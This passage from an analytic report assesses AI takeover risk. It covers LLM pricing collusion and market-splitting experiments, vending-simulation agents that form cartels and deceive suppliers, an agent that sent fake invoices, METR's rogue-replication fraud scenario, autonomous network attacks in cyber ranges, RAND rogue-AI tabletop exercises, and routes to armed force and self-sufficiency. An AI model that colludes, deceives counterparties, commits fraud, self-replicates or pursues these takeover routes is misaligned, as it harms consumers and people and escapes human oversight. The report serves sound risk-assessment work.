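An index of 0 means that the sellers earned what competitors would, and 1 means that they earned as much as a monopoly. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and the sellers earned 27.19 on average:

(27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 ÷ 11.46 ≈ 0.43

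| Sellers | Average profit | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a reminder that undercutting sells more | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, with the same reminder and a preference for early profit | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, with a warning not to undermine profitability | 27.19 | 0.43 |

The second row is surprising because economic theory predicts that impatient sellers will collude less, since a future price war should matter less to them. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future at all made the model focus more on it.

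A single index can hide a lot of variation. The median profit for GPT-5.2 was 29.19, an index of 0.60, so some runs with low profits pulled the average down. Two sellers that always charged the average price of 1.79 would each have earned about 32.5. The GPT-5.2 sellers earned much less, so their prices must have varied widely around that average.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the agents might have been bad at competing. Fish and colleagues therefore looked at the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agents' notes with warnings about price wars, the agents set higher prices. Concern in the notes about price wars was therefore part of the cause, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because it appeared so rarely. The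 agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several periods, much as a cartel punishes a member that cheats.

### Dividing up the market

Firms can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) had pairs of identical agents run two firms for 50 rounds. In each round, the firms chose how much of two products to make (Cournot competition). The price of each product was 100 − *Q* ÷ 2, where *Q* is the two firms' total output of that product. The first firm could make a unit of product A for 40 and a unit of product B for 50, and the second firm's costs were reversed.

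If the firms compete, the cheaper producer of each product makes about 47 units, the other firm makes about 27, and the price is 63.33. If each firm has one product to itself, it makes 60 units and charges 70. In a run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the products completely between them and never re-entered the markets they had left. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 72.6% of its competitive level. Two perfect monopolies would have reduced it to about 67%, so buyers suffered more than four-fifths of the maximum loss this kind of cartel could cause.

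Some of this specialisation was efficient, since each firm gave up the product it made at a higher cost. But the agents also split the market when the costs were 49 and 50, a difference too small for efficiency to explain much. A more serious weakness is that the prompt came close to suggesting the result by telling the agents that making none of a product might be justified if it raised profit. Many of the six models could divide a market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers.

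### Sellers from different companies

Both experiments mostly matched a model against a copy of itself. If copies collude because they think alike, a market with several different models should be more competitive, as Drexler's case for diverse AI systems would suggest. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in markets of four sellers that could not communicate, using inexpensive models from four providers. Lee tested every market where all sellers used the same model, every market where two sellers used one model and two used another, and the market where each seller used a different model. Each was run 20 times.

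Markets of Claude or Gemini sellers captured 72 to 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, and DeepSeek markets captured 24 per cent. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the loss of customers cancelled out the gain from charging more. Judged by prices alone, the GPT sellers would have looked like the most successful cartel.

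Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made a mixed market more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and adding Claude made it less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, ahead of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and the models that pushed prices up benefited least. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, the seller with the lower prices earned more.

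This gives Drexler's argument limited support. Diversity helped when it was greatest, but using two different models could be worse than using one. His argument also requires that agents have a reason to expose one another, and these sellers had none.

### Shops that can make deals

Agents that can message one another have a simpler way to fix prices. The company Andon Labs tests this in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents run vending machines at the same location for a year. In July 2026, the company had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

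All three sellers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. An assessor who counted agreements would have recorded a cartel, even though customers could still buy below the agreed minimum.

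The newest models did not collude in any of four games against each other, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

However, all three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told one supplier that it was already getting prices that another supplier had refused to give it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. It also made the most money in the arena, with an average final balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Converting these balances into a collusion index would require knowing what perfect competitors and a monopoly would have earned in the same games.

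### Could agents pay for their own growth?

The profits of a pricing cartel go to the firms that own the agents. To gain power of their own, agents would have to keep some of the money and decide how to spend it. METR's 2024 study of "rogue replication" considered agents that escape human control, earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. Its main example of income was business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and request a payment. If the agents took 5 per cent of that market, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents buying enough chips to grow to a large scale.

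At Epoch AI's figure of $1 to $10 for an hour's worth of human software work, $300 million a year would pay for the work of roughly 3,400 to 34,000 people around the clock. That would be a large criminal organisation but tiny compared with Karnofsky's 300 million copies. The result depends on the agents spending everything on computing and on a share of the fraud market that METR assumed rather than measured.

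Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have since tested some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in obtaining resources, copying a model's files out of its developer's systems, running copies elsewhere and keeping them running. The five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

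Agents have also tried to earn real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models founded 15 businesses, each with $1,000, and every business lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had its own bank account and debit card, and that the agents worked without human help.

| Model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss per business |
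|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had ranked first in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, turning $500 into an average of about $15,500 over a simulated year of running a vending business. The real businesses had only 77 hours and had to find customers for new products, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat simulated profits as an estimate of what a population of AI agents could earn.

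The businesses also had to follow rules against unsolicited sales messages, which a criminal population would ignore. Agents with looser instructions also failed in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing, while spending around $2,800 on running the models and $360 on purchases. Running the models therefore cost about $5.60 per agent per hour, although nearly all the agents were idle most of the time. To fund itself, a population of agents would have to earn more than it costs to run.

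One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices immediately, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about honest business than about fraud, which was the main source of income in METR's analysis. A budget based on earnings also leaves out stolen computing power, which the July agents obtained without earning any money.

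### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose economic control without any AI earning or stealing money for itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if AIs do not collude and each one does roughly what its owner asks.

They argue that the economy serves people because firms need them as customers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and around 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. If AI can do the same work for less, wages decline and people have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what people want. Competition also pushes firms to let AI decide whom to hire, what to invest in and which suppliers to use, because firms that wait for human approval would fall behind. Workers who expect AI to replace them also have less reason to learn the skills that would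 keep them useful.

In the milder outcome, people get richer while losing influence. Suppose people direct 90 of every 100 units of spending today. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and people direct 200 of them, their spending more than doubles, but their share falls from 90 to 20 per cent. Ordinary economic statistics would show a boom. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

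Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would help people's incomes, but they think it would move the problem into politics. A state needs its citizens' cooperation much less when its revenue comes from AI rather than from taxing them, and citizens who get their income from the state depend on it much more.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning the AI systems might not keep people in control, because the work would be too fast and complex to supervise closely, and owners who insisted on supervising it would lose business to those who did not. If the systems did obey their owners, the result might instead be extreme inequality between people, with the owners still in control. Competition makes it hard for one owner to slow down, but it doesn't rule out a law that binds all of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human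 oversight of critical decisions, though they expect firms and countries to look for ways around such rules.

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve while human institutions weaken. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such gradual scenarios share. But AI development needs investors, reliable electricity and working supply chains. A crisis that damaged these could stop the process before people lost control, although the crisis might itself be a disaster.

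The argument for gradual disempowerment has little direct evidence so far. It describes incentives but does not estimate how quickly they would take effect. Firms face little pressure to hand whole businesses to agents that cannot yet make a profit on their own, but they can delegate pricing long before they would trust an AI to run everything. The point of no return is also harder to date when control is lost gradually, because each delegation may be easy to reverse at first but hard to reverse once many others depend on it.

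### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These suggestions overlap with four broader indicators of economic control, for which the available data are uneven:

| Indicator | Data in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assets that agents hold or can spend | Exact balances from small experiments |
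| Share of transactions that agents make | Counts in simulated markets, which do not show the share in the real economy |
| Decisions without human approval | Indirect evidence from firms that use AI to set prices |
| Cost of removing the agents | No published estimate that covers a whole firm or market |

The amount of money agents can move without a person's approval is a better measure of their control than the assets they own. An agent that manages a $1 billion pension fund may own nothing and still have far more influence than one with $1,000 in its own account. Assets are easy to count in an experiment, though. The 15 businesses began with $15,000 and lost about $2,740 of it.

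The share of transactions made by AI agents can be high even when the agents control very little. Trading software may place a million orders a day under rules that people wrote, while a single decision to buy another company can matter more than all of them. Kulveit and colleagues note that algorithms already make some trading and logistics decisions, though people still guide most economic activity.

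Pricing offers the best evidence on decisions made without human approval. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms adopting AI pricing raised their markups faster. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing. These facts show that firms are delegating more pricing work to AI, but not how many prices change without human approval.

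Even a count of approvals could be misleading, because a manager who has to approve 1,000 purchases in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each and may approve them all. Recording how often people reject decisions, and whether they understand the ones they accept, would be more informative. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Firms that took this seriously would need such records anyway.

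The cost of removal says the most about the point of no return, because it measures what people would have to give up to take back control. A rough formula is:

cost of removal = daily loss without the agents × days needed to replace them + cost of the replacement

Suppose a company would lose $2 million for each day without its agents. If the staff who used to do the work are still at the company and can take over in five days, it loses $10 million. If they have left and the company needs 90 days to hire and train replacements, it loses $180 million. The agents have the same capabilities in both cases and own nothing.

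A company could measure part of this by switching its agents off for a planned day and recording what stopped working. The test would be harder in a shared market, where, as Reid and colleagues noted, no one firm controls all the agents. A firm could learn what it loses when its own agents stop, but not what would happen if all the others had to stop on the same day.

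## Infrastructure and armed force: network tests and tabletop exercises

Assessors cannot give hostile AI agents control of a real power grid or army to see what they would do, so they use two substitutes. Security researchers build imitation computer networks and let AI models attack them, which gives exact success rates against an artificial target. Policy researchers run tabletop exercises, in which people play officials, companies or AIs in an invented crisis. These exercises show how people might respond, but the designers often decide beforehand what the AIs have achieved.

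Network tests and tabletop exercises leave a gap between them. A network test ends once the model controls the computers, while a tabletop exercise may begin with agents already running factories. Whether agents could get from controlling computers to controlling armed force is debated, with much less data to support either side.

### A hardened network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls its imitation networks cyber ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model has to find a way in that the builders did not intend.

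AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
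| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, the $15,000 that Andon Labs gave its 15 agent-run businesses would pay for 89 such attacks, so money would hardly limit a population of agents trying to carry them out.

As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the five months that some news coverage contrasted with the five hours is how long people took to build the network. It doesn't show how long a skilled human team would need to break into it.

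Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. OpenAI applies its highest cyber rating, Critical, to a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models.

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all twelve. More importantly, all twelve runs were against the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but not what share of the world's company networks it could enter.

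A different set of tests suggests that the share may be well below 100 per cent. GPT-6 Astra won every completed run on Zero Energy, but according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved only 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What made the test easier or harder than a real attack

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with tighter restrictions. They still help estimate the models' capability, as opposed to their propensity.

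A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of how well models move around inside a network than of how well they get into one. These are different skills, so AISI plans to test models separately with and without that foothold in the next version.

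The most important omission for estimating takeover capability is that nobody responded to the attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had automated protection but no security team and no AI system responding to incidents. A model could set off alarms without consequences. Hugging Face took about two days to cut off its attackers in July. Both Astra models' median times were within two days, but a security team that noticed them after three hours would have caught even the fastest run before it finished.

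Some of Zero Energy's differences from real networks could have made it either easier or harder to attack. It was small and had no cloud services or real users. Real users make mistakes that attackers can exploit, and old, forgotten systems offer further ways in, but a bigger network takes longer to explore. AISI calls its results a floor, because larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide might improve them. That is fair as a description of what the models could do in this network, but it doesn't follow that a defended company would fare worse than Zero Energy did.

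### How quickly the record changed

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack focused on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

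AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. An assessor who had tested only the first version of Mythos Preview would have had outdated results within weeks, although the model's name had not changed.

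Of the three ranges, Cooling Tower comes closest to testing whether agents could seize infrastructure. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial machines. The later successes are more informative, but the network was small and had no active defenders. Attackers who wanted to hold a real power station, rather than briefly disrupt it, would also have to deal with staff who can operate equipment by hand.

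AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But the test set contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test cannot measure how much further its abilities go.

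### Why success rates don't multiply

Multiplying these figures by the number of agents can give a badly wrong estimate of what a population could do. If one agent sometimes breaks into a network, a thousand agents won't necessarily break into it a thousand times as often, or break into a thousand networks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 per cent of its attacks on company networks. Multiplying by 50 agents gives 500 per cent, which is not a probability. If the 50 attempts on a network were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

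1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 per cent

But copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. The 10 per cent might be an average over many networks, one in ten of which has a flaw that every copy finds, while the rest have none that any copy can find. Fifty agents would then do no better than one. The same individual success rate is compatible with very different results for the group:

| Assumption about the networks | One agent | 50 agents against one network |
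|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 10% chance | 10% | 99.5% |
| Half the networks resist every copy, and each attempt on the others has a 20% chance | 10% | 50% |
| All copies succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |

The available tests show signs of both patterns. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the same range, so five fresh attempts would have had about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, and a thousand copies with the same budget might not have either, though AISI accepts that more time or different instructions could have changed the result. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded, so extra copies could only have saved time.

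Targets can also share weaknesses. If one agent has a 10 per cent chance of breaching each of 100 companies, then on average ten lose control of their networks. If the companies' defences are unrelated, the chance that 50 or more are breached is practically zero. If all 100 depend on the same software, there may instead be a 10 per cent chance that all are breached and a 90 per cent chance that none are. The average is still ten, but the second case matters much more to an assessor worried about takeover, because breaches at 100 companies at once could overwhelm the people who would normally help each one recover.

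Defenders change the odds as well. Suppose agents attack a network one after another, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of getting in and a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that makes the company shut them all out. Every attempt either succeeds, triggers the alarm or does neither. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the agents ever get in is:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 67 per cent

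Adding more agents cannot raise the chance of success any further. Simultaneous attacks might outpace the defenders' response, but they would also be easier to notice. If the first victim warns others, an attack on one company can lower the chance of success everywhere else.

These calculations leave out cooperation, which could raise the numbers, as it did in some of the puzzle games. To estimate what a population could do to many networks, AISI would need to run groups of agents against several different ranges, with defenders who respond and warn one another.

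### RAND's robot insurgency

An exercise by RAND, an American policy research organisation, focuses on defenders at the national level. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the President, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

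The scenario had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. By then the agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

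Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials and the third had only one official, so a view shared by all four groups is unlikely to come from a single profession's habits.

All the groups struggled to work out who had attacked. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread. A government can't easily do both, and a week of preparing for war with China would make it harder to ask for that help. Agents could neutralise much of their opposition, in Kokotajlo's sense, just by remaining unidentified.

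RAND allowed a week for working out who was responsible, which is plausible. In July, OpenAI took about nine days from the first theft of data at Hugging Face to connect its own agents to the attack, even though it had the agents' records.

The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but nobody had a list of the vulnerable machines or a procedure for reaching their manufacturers, some of which were abroad. In one group, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that a shutdown would rely on. All four groups wanted backups for essential systems and a way to talk to Beijing. They also identified steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

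This is useful evidence about the strength of the opposition, the hardest of the five quantities to estimate. It shows that experienced officials lacked specific information and tools, which a government could check and fix. It provides no evidence that agents could do what the scenario describes. Smith and colleagues chose a severe loss of control to explore it, and every player was on the government's side, so no one had to work out how the agents would have reached the factories.

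Governments might also respond later than RAND's players did if the crisis were less obvious than an attack that kills 26 people in one city. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which criminals used a fictional government-backed model for large-scale cyberattacks. One of the main disputes was over when such attacks become a national crisis rather than a routine problem. In the second turn, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first model's developer. If agents caused damage gradually, a government could still be deciding whether to act when it was too late to act effectively.

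### Countermeasures, and exercises with an AI player

In the second turn, every RAND group wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Michael Vermeer, a co-author of the exercise, examined the most drastic options in a separate 2025 RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered a pulse from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue AI inside computer systems. He concluded that existing tools might not work against an AI that had already spread worldwide.

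All three would also damage the side that used them. Shutting down the internet would cut the links between agents, but also those between the governments, companies and engineers trying to coordinate a response. An AI strong enough to hunt down the first one would need wide access to the world's computers, and people would have to trust it with that access. If the players were right that they needed trusted communications and lists of machines before the crisis, these options are a poor substitute for that preparation.

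Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress. Players took the parts of governments, AI companies and the AIs, and each turn moved the story forward. Having someone play the AIs fills one gap in RAND's design, because that player has to choose when to cooperate, what to hide and which human rivalries to exploit. Other players can then discover that a plan that looked safe depends on the AIs' goodwill.

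But the AI player is still a person, who thinks at human speed, can attend to only one conversation at a time and has probably heard many stories about AI takeover. The player also can't test whether a proposed hack or weapon would work, so the facilitator has to decide. The result depends on the rules, the starting position and the facilitator's judgement, all of which may be the same in every run, so 15 takeovers in 25 exercises would not mean that takeover had a 60 per cent chance.

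Exercises can support firmer conclusions when designers change one factor and keep the rest the same. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or with better-protected infrastructure. If groups that could identify the attacker quickly agreed on a response in the first turn and the others did not, that would be evidence about which preparations are worth paying for. Separating the effect from ordinary differences between groups would take many more than four runs.

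### From networks to weapons

The Hugging Face incident prompted Cotra to set out a path to takeover that ends with agents seizing hard power, meaning armed force. Steckler argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that this step is much harder than such accounts assume. He once commanded a military company responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. He thinks agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it.

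He sees three ways for AI to gain hard power. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten military leaders into standing down. He argues against the first by pointing to the size and physical nature of the US armed forces, which have over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate and guard most of their equipment and keep it off the internet. Even drones that use AI need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult, and they run on narrow software instead of the general-purpose models that might try to take over.

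Agents could seize an army through its computers only if the army first replaced most of this equipment with AI-controlled machines. Steckler thinks that would take a long time, because the US military is slow to adopt even technology that plainly works. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made mounted troops obsolete, and its nuclear command systems used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Meanwhile, people would learn about the dangers of AI from smaller incidents.

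Steckler takes those smaller incidents seriously. He worries about poorly controlled AI in military settings today, and thinks talk of robot coups may lead defence officials to dismiss the whole subject. He accepts that no single obstacle to a takeover is insurmountable, but argues that a takeover would require many unlikely events to happen together.

The calculation behind that argument has the same weakness as multiplying agents' success rates. Suppose a takeover requires the removal of four obstacles, each with a 20 per cent chance of being removed. If they are independent, the chance that all four are removed is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an arms race, and that each obstacle has an 80 per cent chance of being removed if it happens and about a 13 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each obstacle still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance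 that all four are removed is about 4 per cent, some 26 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on whether one event could remove several obstacles, which Steckler's examples of slow peacetime procurement can't settle.

The opposing case is that such an event could make governments and militaries depend on AI, as they do near the end of Cotra's path. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains why officials might let this happen. Militaries would be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but a government that feared a rival was about to deploy them could rush its own into service without adequate safeguards. Agents would then not need to break into an army's systems, because people would already have given them control of its weapons.

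Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, such as a head of state or the head of an AI company. AI acting alone could also take two of the routes it describes. Agents with strong hacking skills could take over autonomous weapons that a military had already deployed. AI systems that design their successors could also build hidden loyalties into each generation, until some of those successors controlled weapons. Even a human-led coup might end in an AI takeover if the leaders relied on systems that only pretended to be loyal. All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published its report.

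### How much force would be enough?

The figure of 2 million troops may greatly overstate how much force a takeover would require. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those troops could keep the rest of the armed forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers. Three battalions of 800 would total 2,400, about 0.12 per cent of US military personnel. Automating even a small part of an army could therefore create a serious risk if that part was near the capital or controlled communications.

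Whether the rest of the army stays out of a coup matters as much as the size of the force taking part. Soldiers may stay in their barracks because they sympathise with the coup's leaders, expect them to win or don't want to shoot their colleagues. None of these reasons obviously applies when the force is made up of machines that have stopped obeying people. An openly hostile robot battalion might unite the other 99.88 per cent of the army against it. Agents would do better to act behind a human leader or forge orders that looked legitimate, so deception and control of communications matter more than the number of weapons.

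This makes Steckler's description of his company less reassuring. Helicopters that hackers can't disable still need fuel, spare parts and crews who know whose orders to follow. If agents controlled the networks that carry those orders, as some of RAND's players feared, even unharmed crews might not know whom to fight. Couriers, radios and prearranged codes would help, so the agents would not automatically gain power from the confusion. But the number of working helicopters doesn't measure how well the military could respond.

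Today's evidence favours Steckler on whether AI could seize weapons directly, because no network test has come near military equipment and the equipment he describes needs human crews. The evidence gives much less support to the claim that AI couldn't gain armed force by persuading or deceiving the people who command it, because his facts about equipment don't address that route. His position would also weaken if armed forces bought many autonomous weapons. An assessor could track this by estimating how many armed units could act without a human crew and how few AI systems control them.

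Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If there were three suppliers and one company's systems had a hidden fault, the other two companies' systems could still resist. This protection would be much weaker if all three companies built on the same underlying model.

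## An AI population that needs no people: the self-sufficiency threshold

In 2026, AI agents that seized a country's weapons would still depend on people for electricity. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes that forecasters try to estimate when that dependence will end. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they rely on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

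### Why the definition includes the industry

The self-sufficiency threshold depends on how widely companies have deployed AI, as well as on how capable it is. A model could have every skill needed to run the world's power stations and still fall short. If people were still doing the maintenance by hand when they died, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed.

Cotra expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their research as they can, and they could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that lag behind. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about what will happen, which she finds more useful than disagreeing about what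 "artificial general intelligence" means.

She considered a more direct question, whether "AI systems could take over the world if they were working together", but found it more confusing, partly because people don't agree on what counts as a takeover. Self-sufficiency is easier to define. It is also mechanically linked to the worst outcome, because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running.

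Even with a clear definition, the threshold is hard to observe, because nobody would run the decisive experiment of removing all the people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are.

### What people still do along the chain

An online atlas by Globaia divides the physical supply chain of AI into 109 stages across 15 countries. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. A population that could run 108 of the stages would still depend on people for the last one, though some failures would take much longer than others to stop the computers:

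| Link | What people still do in 2026 | Roughly how soon a failure would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Maintain pumps and chillers, fix leaks | Minutes to hours |
| Power | Build and maintain power stations, repair lines | Hours to days, once backup supplies run out |
| Repair | Replace failed parts, often in spaces built for human bodies | Months to years |
| Robots | Build them, service them and do what they can't | Months to years |
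| Chip plants | Fix and adjust machines, using know-how that is often unwritten | Years, as existing chips wear out |
| Mines | Handle the jobs that machines on site can't | Years, once stocks run out |
| Transport | Drive most lorries, crew ships, load and unload | Days for fuel, years for chips |

The chip plants have the most specialised dependencies. *The Machine Behind AI*, an online survey of the supply chain, names two German firms, Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, as the only makers of certain parts for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Mines and cables need more common skills, but they need them in thousands of places. Even if a robot can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

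Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She would like someone to map the whole chain of work involved, count the people in it, and track how that number falls.

The last column of the table shows how much an AI population would need to sustain itself indefinitely. Suppose AIs could handle power, cooling and repair but could not make chips, and that 10 per cent of their chips failed each year. Half would still be working after about six and a half years. The number of copies might grow during that time, because the AIs could rewrite their software to fit more copies on each chip. A population could therefore fall well short of Cotra's definition and still have years to build what it lacked. Cotra expects the software gains to run out eventually, after which growth would require new mines, chip plants and power stations. Over longer periods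 the AIs would also have to replace scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

### Robots: bodies, brains and breakdowns

In June 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee put the chance that AI would become self-sufficient within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

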